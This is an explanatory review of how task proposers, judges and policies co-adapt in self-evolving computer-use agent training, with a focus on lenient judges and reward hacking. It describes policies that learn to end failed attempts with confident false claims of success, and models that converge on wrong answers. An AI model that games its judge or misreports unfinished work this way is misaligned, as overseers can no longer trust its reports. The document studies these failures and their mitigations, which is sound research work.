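# Co-adaptation failures between task proposers, judges and policies in self-evolving agent training

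## How task proposers, policies and judges are trained together

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that improves by practising on tasks that no person wrote or marked. In training, a *proposer* writes the tasks, a *policy* (the agent under training) attempts them, and a *judge* decides whether each attempt succeeded. Some papers call the proposer a challenger, a curriculum generator or a prompt generator, and the judge an evaluator, a critic or a reward model. Automating all three roles removes most of the human labour from training, but it also removes the person who would have noticed an absurd task or a wrong mark.

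### Computer-use agents and the shortage of checked tasks

Much of the work on such loops concerns computer-use agents, which receive screenshots and operate software by clicking, typing and scrolling. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for graphical user interfaces, models the setting as a decision process with a hidden state. The computer holds files, databases, application memory and network connections, and a screenshot shows only part of this. A judge that works from screenshots has the same restricted view, so its only evidence that a file has the right contents may be a message that reads "saved".

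The best agents now handle short desktop jobs well. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a standard benchmark of such jobs. Training tasks are harder to obtain, because each one needs an instruction, a prepared machine state and a check that decides whether the job was done. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing one such set by hand takes hours of expert effort, and each new application needs its own set-up procedure and its own ways of inspecting the result. *UI-Mate* (2026) attributes this effort to the need for consistency, since the instruction, set-up and check must all assume the same starting conditions and completion criteria. At a minimum, the check must return 0 on the untouched machine and 1 on a correctly finished one.

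A check can pass that test and still be bad. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the check inspects only the waypoints, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. To find such gaps, *OSWorld 2.0* had two people complete every task, ran several leading agents through it and fixed the faults this exposed. The final tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each.

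Having people mark finished attempts is no less work. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected careful human verdicts on 1,019 trajectories (records of the screenshots, actions and agent's own text from one attempt). The labelling took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each trajectory they kept. Wang and colleagues trained on 10,858 tasks. At that rate, marking a single pass with eight attempts at each task would take about 68,000 hours. Training labels can be rougher than benchmark labels, but a tenth of the effort would still take thousands of hours.

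Models can take over the checking in two ways. Coding agents can write a program that inspects the machine, which is how Wang and colleagues produced 32,112 tasks with checks. Alternatively, a vision-language model can judge the trajectory. The second method requires no access to the machine's internals and works on live websites and open-ended requests. Sun and colleagues describe it as fast becoming standard practice.

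### Learning from a yes-or-no reward

Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In computer use, the reward is usually one number at the end of the attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Hu and colleagues put typical attempts at 50 to 200 steps, and the reward doesn't show which steps mattered. The simplest way to use it is to train the policy to imitate only the attempts that received a 1.

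Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead. The policy makes G attempts at the same task, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then raises the probability of what the policy did in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. With eight attempts and two successes, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight receive the same mark, every advantage is zero and the task provides no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty checkers, warns that the method makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

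A proposer's tasks are therefore most useful when the policy solves them some of the time. Zero-or-one rewards vary most when the policy succeeds half the time, so several systems reward or prompt the proposer according to the policy's success rate, as measured by the judge.

### One turn of the loop

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early complete version of the loop on real websites, in which each turn has four steps.

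For a well-known site, the proposer receives only the website's name (e.g. Amazon.com) and writes tasks that a visitor might want done, such as adding a specific product to the cart. For less familiar sites, screenshots from human demonstrations can supply the missing context.

The policy then attempts the task. At each step it receives a screenshot with a number on every clickable element, writes some brief reasoning and chooses an action. The attempt ends when the policy submits an answer or reaches ten steps.

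The judge then receives the last three screenshots and the final answer, and returns a verdict of 0 or 1. It has no access to the website's database.

In the update, the policy learns to imitate the reasoning and actions in every accepted run, while rejected runs are discarded. The cycle repeats with the improved policy. The proposer and the judge, both prompted general-purpose models, stay frozen.

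The design relies on Zhou and colleagues' argument that a vision-language model is better at proposing plausible tasks and recognising a successful result, such as a shopping cart with the right product in it, than at carrying out the tasks. They tested this by using Qwen2VL-7B, a small open model, as both proposer and judge. As an agent, that model completed only 7.5% of the tasks in their WebArena Easy test. The policy's success rate still rose from 18.0% to 23.1%, which is hard to explain as imitation of a stronger model.

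The form of the judgement mattered a lot. A judge that scored every step was too generous, and the policy trained on its scores ended up worse than it had started. When the judge wrote small programs to check success, it often invented the criteria, such as a nonexistent web address, which made most tasks impossible to pass.

In the main runs, with Claude 3 Sonnet as proposer and judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 14.9% to 22.3% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, and from 18.0% to 24.6% on WebArena Easy, which uses self-hosted copies of sites. The starting scores are for a policy already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The WebArena gain is more reliable because programs checked those results, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet graded both the training runs and the final test on WebVoyager. Human reviewers disagreed with its grades on only 8.6% of individual runs.

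In later systems, more of the roles change during training. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for desktop software in which the proposer keeps a written guidebook to each program and expands it after every round using the judge's verdicts and descriptions. A mistake by the judge can therefore affect the next batch of tasks even though the proposer is not retrained. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the proposer, policy and judge on search questions. The proposer receives the highest reward when the judge's marks on repeated attempts at a question split evenly.

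| System | Proposer | Judge | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAE, Zhou and colleagues | Frozen; prompted with a website's name or screenshots | Frozen | Trained by imitating accepted runs |
| SEAgent, Sun and colleagues | Prompted with a growing guidebook | Fine-tuned before the loop, then fixed | Trained with GRPO, plus a penalty for actions judged wrong |
| Agentic Self-Learning, Sun and colleagues | Trained | Trained | Trained; the three roles share weights and take turns |

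### True success and judged success

Every part of the loop responds to the judge's verdicts, so it matters how wrong those verdicts can be. An attempt is a true success if it completes the task, and a judged success if the judge says it does. Let p be the true pass rate, the share of attempts at a task that are true successes, and let q be the judged pass rate, the share that are judged successes. Let s be the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and let f be the share of failures that it accepts.

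A fraction p of all attempts succeed, and the judge accepts s of those. The remaining 1 − p fail, and the judge accepts f of those. Adding the two groups gives

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the policy succeeds at a hard task 10% of the time (p = 0.10), and the judge accepts 95% of successes (s = 0.95) and 30% of failures (f = 0.30). Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 270 of the 900 failures. The judged pass rate is therefore 36.5%, more than three times the true rate. Because 270 of the 365 accepted runs are failures, a policy that imitates accepted runs would copy failures about three-quarters of the time. The proposer also gets wrong information, because a task that the policy can barely do looks moderately difficult. In the extreme case, an impossible task (p = 0) on which the judge accepts half of all failures has a judged pass rate of q = 0.5, which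 is ideal for practice by the usual measure of difficulty.

Training often survives such errors by the checker. Gupta and Joshi explain why using an equivalent of the formula, which can be rewritten as q = f + (s − f)·p. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant f cancels out. Before the division by the standard deviation, this leaves the true signal multiplied by s − f, or 0.65 in the example. Learning slows down but keeps its direction as long as s exceeds f. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reward noise with the same two kinds of error.

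The reassurance depends on s and f being the same for every task and every attempt, and there is little reason to expect that in a self-evolving loop. Some tasks are harder to judge from a screen than others, and some failed attempts look more like successes than others. The rates also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without reference answers, that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. An f measured before training may therefore soon be out of date.

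### When the parts fit one another's errors

Three failures follow when f varies. In drift to leniently judged tasks, the proposer shifts toward tasks with a high f because false acceptances make them look learnable. In exploitation of blind spots, the policy learns to produce the kinds of attempt that the judge regularly misjudges, such as an unfinished job with a confident closing statement. In curriculum collapse, the proposed tasks narrow to ones the policy no longer learns from because they are too easy, repetitive or needlessly complicated.

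These failures arise through a process commonly called co-adaptation, in which one of the three parts changes to fit another part's errors instead of the real goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it as one of three drivers of reward hacking, along with the loss of information when a rich goal is reduced to a simple score and the pressure of optimising that score. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), co-adaptation differs from the more familiar case of one optimiser exploiting a fixed score because the evaluator changes as well as the policy. This happens, for example, when someone repairs the evaluator after an exploit and later training responds to the repair.

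*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader notion of co-evolution but sets a stricter test for it: at least two components must change, and each must put pressure on the other to change further. PAE fails this test because its policy can exploit a blind spot, but its proposer will not respond by supplying more tasks that contain it. In Agentic Self-Learning, any two of the three roles can adapt to each other.

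A frozen judge has a fixed set of blind spots, which people can look for by marking a fresh sample of attempts by hand. When several parts of the loop are trained together, the loop's own measurements can improve while the work gets no better. *False Frontiers* (2026) describes this in search agents that learn from answers supplied by their own proposer. Ordinary mistakes in those answers would make the proposer and the policy disagree more often, but in what the paper terms "co-cheating", the two converge on the same wrong answer, so agreement rises and looks like progress. This can happen without either model intending it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that policies, task generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance under independent criteria stalls or declines.

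Researchers disagree about where co-adaptation failures begin and how to prevent them. Some blame the judge, whose lenient verdicts give the policy something to exploit. Others blame the proposer, which can collect reward for tasks that teach little even when the judge marks them correctly. A third group thinks the deciding factor is which tasks enter the training pool, and that checking each one strictly beforehand can make up for weaknesses in both models. In Agentic Self-Learning, an untrained judge's marks became close to random on the proposer's hardest questions, which supports the view that the judge must keep learning along with the proposer and policy. Still others argue that no arrangement of models inside the loop is enough, and that both training and testing need evidence from outside it, above all tasks that people have written and checked.

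## The view that the judge is the weak part: lenient verdicts and policies that exploit them

The simplest explanation of co-adaptation failures is that judges accept too many failed attempts. While a false rejection wastes or discourages a good attempt, a false acceptance teaches the policy to repeat a failure, and the policy can then produce more failures of the same kind.

### How often judges accept failed attempts

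For the OSReward benchmark (July 2026), Sun and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 human-labelled trajectories. Agents from four model families produced the trajectories on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and 57% were failures. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge received the last five screenshots, plus the agent's written reasoning and actions from every step.

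The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of attempts, just short of the 90% that Sun and colleagues call a common working standard for training. Like Opus, most of the other judges erred toward leniency. Across all 27 judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one, and among the strongest by about two to one. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of an unfinished task.

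Sun and colleagues also assembled a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the human markers had disagreed on. The most accurate judge scored 69.7% on this set. Rejecting every attempt would score about the same, because 70% of them were failures. The table shows the shares of successes (s) and failures (f) that each judge accepted, and the difference s − f, which scales the training signal.

| Judge | s, full set | f, full set | s − f | s, hard set | f, hard set | s − f |
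|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 0.80 | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 0.78 | 91% | 55% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 0.66 | 91% | 83% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 0.46 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |

Error rates on the hard set are higher than in everyday use because Sun and colleagues chose its attempts for their difficulty. But a policy that earns reward for failures that look convincing will produce more attempts like these, so a judge's performance on ordinary attempts can overstate how well it will perform during training.

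Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the agent's text. When they removed the agent's reasoning and action text, the judge's accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of its verdicts changed. Giving the judge different screenshots changed its accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as change when the same judge marks the same attempt twice. A judge that relies heavily on the agent's account is likely to accept a failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success.

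The text also contains evidence, such as what the agent typed several screens earlier. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the record of actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. A judge can therefore do without most of the agent's commentary if it still has the record of actions.

### How a policy comes to exploit a blind spot

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without representing the judge or aiming to deceive it. The process starts by chance, because policies choose their actions partly at random and repeated attempts at a task therefore differ. Suppose the task is to export a report to a particular folder, and all eight attempts fail. Seven stop at an error message. In the eighth, the agent opens the export window, closes it and writes "The report is now in the folder," and the judge accepts the attempt.

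If the judge wrongly accepts one attempt in a group of eight and rejects the rest, GRPO gives the accepted attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A real success would receive the same advantage. The rarer an acceptance is within its group, the larger its advantage, so false acceptances have the most influence on tasks the policy can hardly ever do.

Training then makes everything in the accepted attempt more likely, including the closing sentence. The policy uses the same network weights for every task, so the habit can spread to other tasks. More failures end with a confident claim, the judge accepts more of them, and the next update strengthens the habit.

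A simplified calculation shows how quickly a policy can come to exploit a lenient judge. Suppose the policy always fails at a group of tasks, and 10% of its failures end with a confident claim. The judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. If each round of training makes the policy reproduce the mixture of attempts that the judge accepted, the odds of a confident claim grow fourfold per round. Over three rounds, the share of failures with a confident claim rises from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%, and f, the share of failures the judge accepts, rises from 26% to 73% even though the judge does not change.

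Real training moves more slowly because most methods penalise large departures from the original model. Training also rewards real successes as well as convincing failures. If the judge accepts 95% of successes, successful behaviour spreads faster than the confident claims do, provided the policy succeeds often enough for training to find it. Exploitation is therefore most likely on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability, which proposers usually target.

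In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model often judged the task complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs the judged reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. There was no written claim of success to mislead the judge, so removing the agent's text cannot fully solve the problem.

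### What a better judge changes in training

For SEAgent, a desktop system for computer-use tasks, Sun and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the code editor VS Code with two judges. One was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model, and the other was a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on 860 evaluations written by GPT-4o. On OSWorld attempts, 73.9% of the fine-tuned judge's acceptances were real successes, compared with 41.5% for the general model when it received only the last screenshot and 26.8% when it received the whole sequence.

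| Training method | VS Code success with general judge | VS Code success with fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Imitating actions judged correct | 10.1% | 23.2% |
| Imitation, plus a penalty for actions judged wrong | not reported | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, plus a penalty for actions judged wrong | not reported | 37.7% |

The general judge was too imprecise for training to improve the policy, but the evidence that it made the policy worse is weak. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 23 tasks run three times. If that was the test, the fall from 13.0% to 10.1% is two fewer successes in 69 attempts. The evidence for a difference between the judges is much stronger, with 24 successes against 8 under GRPO.

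What the judge is asked to assess also matters. In PAE, Claude 3 Sonnet worked well when it judged only final outcomes. Zhou and colleagues also had it judge whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, and trained the policy to imitate every approved step. The judge was too generous in this role, and the policy ended up worse than before training. The researchers found that the judge invented facts more often when assessing steps, probably because a single step is harder to assess than a finished result. For example, opening a product page looks sensible even in an attempt that ends with the wrong product in the cart.

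This result supports the view that the judge is the weak part, since both conditions used the same starting policy and the same judge model. It also shows that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its quality as a judge, because the same model can be adequate for one question and harmful for another.

### Judged success without true success

Measuring how far a judge has drifted from the truth takes a lot of work on screen-based tasks, because someone has to mark the attempts again, but it is easier in mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, but hid the answers from the policy and the judge and used them only to measure true accuracy. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor.

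Qwen3-4B served as both policy and judge, writing four answers to each question and then marking them. Zhou used direct preference optimization to train it to favour the accepted answers over the rejected ones. The model had to answer in a short fixed format without its usual reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

Over two rounds, the judged pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In the run that Zhou analysed most closely, the judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 91%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but they became more convincing and, on average, shorter, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

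A control run suggests that the judge was the cause. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the true answer and changed nothing else, the gap between judged and true success did not grow, and accuracy rose by about three points. People wrote the questions, which were fixed in advance, so no proposer could have steered the policy toward them. A lenient judge can therefore cause this failure on its own, although the experiment cannot show that an accurate judge would prevent every other kind of failure.

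The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. Subtracting the true pass rate from the judged pass rate, q = s·p + f·(1 − p), gives

q − p = f·(1 − p) − (1 − s)·p

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 1 − p, the policy's error rate. At 20% accuracy the limit is about 0.80, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.74. When the same model could reason at length, its accuracy on a related set was 84%, so the limit was 0.16, and the gap was 0.09. A strong policy practising on easy tasks therefore has little to gain from a lenient judge, but a proposer that keeps raising the difficulty can keep accuracy low enough for a large gap to remain possible.

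Chance also affects whether a policy exploits its judge. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different family. In three runs the judged pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. A single run that shows no exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Making the judge answer first

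Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem independently and to reject the answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then changed only one thing, requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could still see. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2% on the same 128 questions.

The order matters because a language model's output depends on the text already in its context. If that text contains a tidy solution, the model's supposedly independent calculation tends to follow it to the same result, an effect Zhou calls anchoring. If the judge commits to its own answer first, it then only has to compare two numbers, and a wrong answer can pass only if the judge has made the same mistake.

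The judge solved about 93% of the problems correctly, so an independent judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. In the first version, it accepted 71.9% of them (f), about ten times that limit, so its calculations cannot have been independent of the answers it was checking.

In a stricter version, which Zhou also used as the training reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three training runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Removing the false acceptances stopped the policy from learning from wrong answers, but its accuracy stayed roughly flat. A reliable judge may therefore be necessary for progress but not sufficient.

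Having the judge solve the problem before it grades attempts requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 attempts and measured the gap between judged and true success for the chosen attempts. Solving the problem first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

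That is a serious obstacle for computer use. PAE assumes that a model can recognise a successful result it could not have produced. Desktop tasks also rarely have a single answer to compare against, and many sequences of clicks can lead to an acceptable document. A judge could instead commit to a list of conditions that the finished work must meet, an approach Zhou leaves to future research. Where someone can write a program to inspect the machine's state, the check need not depend on the agent's account.

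### Voting and hiding the agent's text

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, designed a judge for desktop and phone tasks mainly to avoid false acceptances. They argue that errors in positive rewards should do more damage, because a policy learns what to do from a positive reward but learns only one of many ways to fail from a negative one.

Two other reasons support this priority. First, hard tasks produce more failures to misjudge. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, a ten-point rise in f adds 90 wrong verdicts per 1,000 attempts, while a ten-point fall in s adds only 10. Second, training makes falsely accepted behaviour more common and falsely rejected behaviour rarer, which then stops producing errors. False rejections can still do harm if they lead the policy to abandon a correct method.

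The ZeroGUI judge receives every screenshot but none of the agent's written responses. Yang and colleagues prompt it to describe what the screens would look like if the task had succeeded, and then to analyse what happened. This is a mild form of having the judge answer the task itself before grading. They query the judge four times and give a reward only if all four verdicts are positive.

They tested parts of this design on everyday OSWorld applications and reported the precision (the share of acceptances that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes accepted) of each version of the judge. These two figures are enough to calculate how many failures each version accepts for every 100 real successes in the sample.

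| What the judge received | Successes accepted, of 100 | Failures accepted alongside them | Policy's test success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 75 | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 62 | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous votes | 51 | 32 | 27.2% |

The judge that missed the most successes produced the best policy, as Yang and colleagues would predict. But the differences in the final column are small, and with only one training run per version, some of them could be due to chance. Including the agent's text had a clearer effect on the judge, nearly doubling its false acceptances. This supports Sun and colleagues' explanation for the leniency they found in OSReward.

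Even with the strict judge, training seems to have made the policy worse at handling impossible tasks. Training raised the overall OSWorld success rate of UI-TARS-7B, an open computer-use agent, from 17.7% to 20.2%. But the benchmark includes 30 impossible tasks, on which the correct response is to report failure. The published averages imply that success on these fell from about 90% to about 70%, even though the training set contained impossible tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge's false acceptances made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible request.

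Voting reduces a judge's errors only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of failures. If every vote were an independent draw, requiring four unanimous votes would reduce that rate to 0.8%. Now suppose the judge always accepts 25% of the failures and accepts the rest 7% of the time. A single vote still accepts about 30% of failures, but requiring four unanimous votes reduces the rate only to 25%. Repeated votes remove the random errors but leave the consistent ones, which a policy can learn to exploit.

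Judges built on different models also make many of the same mistakes. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues found that the top judges tended to misjudge the same hard attempts, so a majority vote of the best three beat the best single judge by only about one point. At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99% of attempts, but voting cannot identify which judge is right.

Training moves the policy toward errors that language models in general tend to accept. Zhou tested a panel of three models from different companies that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the policy trained against its own judge, and 55% afterwards. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, the figure rose from 41% to 73%. A larger model that played no part in the reward also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

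### Judges trained to catch false successes

Another approach is to train a judge that is less lenient from the start. Sun and colleagues built two such judges, called OS-Shepherd, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. They had several strong models judge a large collection of trajectories and kept only those with nearly unanimous verdicts, which gave about 97,000 training examples with written reasoning. They fine-tuned the judges on these examples, then used reinforcement learning on false successes that the new judges still got wrong some of the time.

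The smaller judge started from Qwen3.5-9B. Training reduced the share of failures it accepted (f) from 40% to 14% on the full OSReward set and from 86% to 42% on the hard set. It also reduced the share of real successes it accepted (s) from 99% to 87% on the full set and from 98% to 66% on the hard set. The difference s − f rose from 0.59 to 0.73 on the full set and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the hard set. The larger judge was only slightly better on the hard set and no better on the full one.

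Cost is a strong argument for judges like OS-Shepherd. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the smaller OS-Shepherd. The leniency correction also carried over to three other benchmarks whose tasks were new to OS-Shepherd.

OS-Shepherd may still inherit the judges' most important errors, because requiring unanimous agreement removes disputed examples from the training data but keeps those on which all the judges make the same mistake. Sun and colleagues also tested it on recorded attempts by agents that had not trained against it, so the results don't show how well it would judge a policy that had. An f of 42% on convincing failures leaves many errors for such a policy to find, and the judge stays fixed while the policy changes. Some researchers therefore propose to keep retraining the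 judge during the loop.

### Correcting the reward for known errors

One can measure the judge's errors and adjust the reward to compensate, instead of improving the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this with a judge that received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their tasks, labelled the outcomes and used the labels to estimate s and f for each operating system.

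Let r be the judge's mark, 1 or 0. Over many attempts, r averages s for true successes and f for failures. The aim is a reward that averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. Subtracting f from every mark changes the two averages to s − f and 0, and dividing by s − f then changes them to 1 and 0. The corrected reward is therefore

r̂ = (r − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, an acceptance scores 0.70/0.65 = 1.08 and a rejection scores −0.30/0.65 = −0.46. Failures receive 1.08 30% of the time and −0.46 the other 70%, which averages to zero. Individual scores are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many attempts.

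Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system. On OSWorld, which runs on Linux, success rose from 28.3% before training to 41.8% after training with the judge's raw marks and 43.2% with corrected marks. On macOSWorld, it rose from 8.4% to 14.9% with raw marks and 20.3% with corrected ones, and on Windows Agent Arena, from 33.1% to 35.7% and 44.2%.

The correction assumes that f stays at its measured value. Suppose the policy learns to make its failures more convincing, so that f rises from 0.30 to 0.90, while the formula still uses 0.30. A failure now receives an average corrected reward of (0.90 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.92, almost as much as a success. If the true success rate is still 10%, the judged pass rate is 90.5% and the corrected estimate of success is 93%. If f rose above 0.95, failures would receive a higher average reward than successes.

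Measuring f again would make the averages correct, but a few random rejections would then dominate the training. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.90, the divisor is only 0.05, so an acceptance is worth 2 and a rejection −18. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the judge's error rates may shift as the agent improves, and that the correction amplifies noise when s and f are close together.

Under GRPO, the correction has no effect at all if s and f are constants. The corrected reward has the form r̂ = a·r + b, with a = 1/(s − f) and b = −f/(s − f). The constant b disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and the factor a disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

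(a·rᵢ + b − a·mean(r) − b) / (a·std(r)) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out this cancellation, which leaves every advantage as it was.

Sumyk and Kosovan avoid it by using proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction, so it does not use GRPO's division within each group. Even so, they concede that shifting and rescaling the reward makes no difference to this family of methods in expectation. The prediction absorbs most of the shift, and the rescaling acts much like a larger training step.

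It is therefore unclear why Sumyk and Kosovan's correction helped. The average gain over raw marks was 5.1 points with a separate agent for each operating system, even though one fixed pair of error rates can do little there except shift and rescale the reward. The gain was only 1.6 points with a single agent for all three systems, where different error rates could at least change the balance between systems. Better-scaled rewards could explain the pattern. So could chance, since they report only one success rate per configuration.

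El Mansouri and colleagues propose a version that does affect GRPO. They correct the marks, then divide by an estimate of the spread of the true rewards instead of the spread of the judge's marks. With two real reward models on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% and from 72.4% to 75.2%. They also tried the simple correction, which should change nothing according to the algebra above, and accuracy changed by −3.7 and +0.8 points. Differences that large between equivalent procedures suggest that chance could also explain the gains.

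Even this version only changes how much weight each task receives. Within a task, every accepted attempt still has a higher reward than every rejected one, so training still favours a failed attempt that the judge accepts over one it rejects. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO keeps the policy above its starting level when the error rates are fixed and s exceeds f, but that guarantee does not cover a policy whose training changes f. No formula based on average error rates can identify which accepted attempts were failures, so finding them requires further evidence about each attempt.

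## The view that the proposer is the weak part: tasks that earn reward but teach little

An accurate grade shows whether the policy solved a task, but not whether the task was worth practising. Some researchers therefore see the proposer as the main weakness, especially when its reward depends on the policy's pass rate.

### Rewards based on the pass rate

The reward for many trained proposers depends mainly on q, the judged pass rate, which the system estimates from a few attempts at each task. This reward has four common forms.

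| Reward | Formula | Highest when | Degenerate tasks it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1 − q, often set to 0 if no attempt passes | q is as low as the rules allow | Contrived or impossible tasks, and tasks on which the judge rejects good work |
| Intermediate difficulty | q(1 − q) | q = 0.5 | Ambiguous tasks, guessing games, and tasks on which the judge accepts about half of all failures |
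| Entropy of the judge's marks | −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) | q = 0.5 | The same, with more tolerance for tasks near 0 or 1 |
| Target pass rate | exp(−β(q − α)²) | q = α | Any task on which chance or judging errors produce a pass rate of α |

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which writes and solves its own coding problems, uses the difficulty reward. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write tasks for tool-using agents, using a target of α = 0.5, and β sets how sharply the reward falls on either side of it. The entropy formula measures how evenly the marks split between 0 and 1. With both rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, a task with q = 0.05 earns 0.29 under entropy and 0.19 under q(1 − q). If the judge gives graded scores, entropy can also be high because the task's requirements are unclear to the judge, so vague instructions may earn a high reward.

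Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for proposing tasks that the policy solves about half the time. If training subtracts the average reward p from each reward, a success counts as 1 − p and a failure as −p. The average squared value is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Under some assumptions about the policy, the strength of the training signal follows the same curve.

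The argument is weaker for GRPO, which Guo and colleagues use to train their agent. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the average squared advantage is 1 in every group with mixed marks. The signal from a task then depends mostly on how often its groups have mixed marks. With eight attempts, all the marks agree about 1% of the time at p = 0.5, 17% at p = 0.2 and 66% at p = 0.05. A task that the policy solves one time in five is therefore almost as likely to provide a signal as one it solves half the time.

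Some systems have no independent check. R-Zero, which trains on self-written maths questions, takes the policy's most common answer as correct. If c is the share of attempts that give that answer, its proposer's reward is min(c, 1 − c) minus a penalty for repetition. *Agent0* (2025) also rewards questions on which the policy's answers disagree. Such a rule can give a badly worded question the maximum reward, because disagreement about what the question means looks the same as difficulty in solving it.

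The choice of curve seems to matter less than expected. *ANCORA* (2026) compares three rewards: 4p(1 − p), one given for exactly one success in a group, and one that decays exponentially as the pass rate rises. Training could run stably or collapse under each of them, depending on the other settings.

### How the proposer drifts toward misjudged tasks

Suppose the proposer earns a reward of q(1 − q) and the judge accepts every true success (s = 1). The table compares three tasks. Two are equally hard, but the judge marks one correctly and the other leniently. The third is moderately difficult, and the judge marks it correctly.

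| Task | p | f | q | q(1 − q) | 1 − q | Real successes among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, judged correctly | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.950 | 100% |
| Hard, judged leniently | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.245 | 0.570 | 12% |
| The same task after the policy exploits the judge | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.086 | 0.095 | 6% |
| Moderate, judged correctly | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.245 | 0.570 | 100% |

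The leniently judged task earns five times as much as the equally hard task judged correctly, so the proposer learns to write more tasks like it. The policy then practises on these tasks, and because 88% of the accepted runs are failures, it mostly learns to produce failures that the judge accepts. Once f reaches 0.9, the judge accepts nearly everything and the reward falls to about 0.09. The proposer can then earn more by finding another kind of task on which the judge accepts about 40% of failures. If this cycle repeated, the policy would train on one kind of misjudged task after another.

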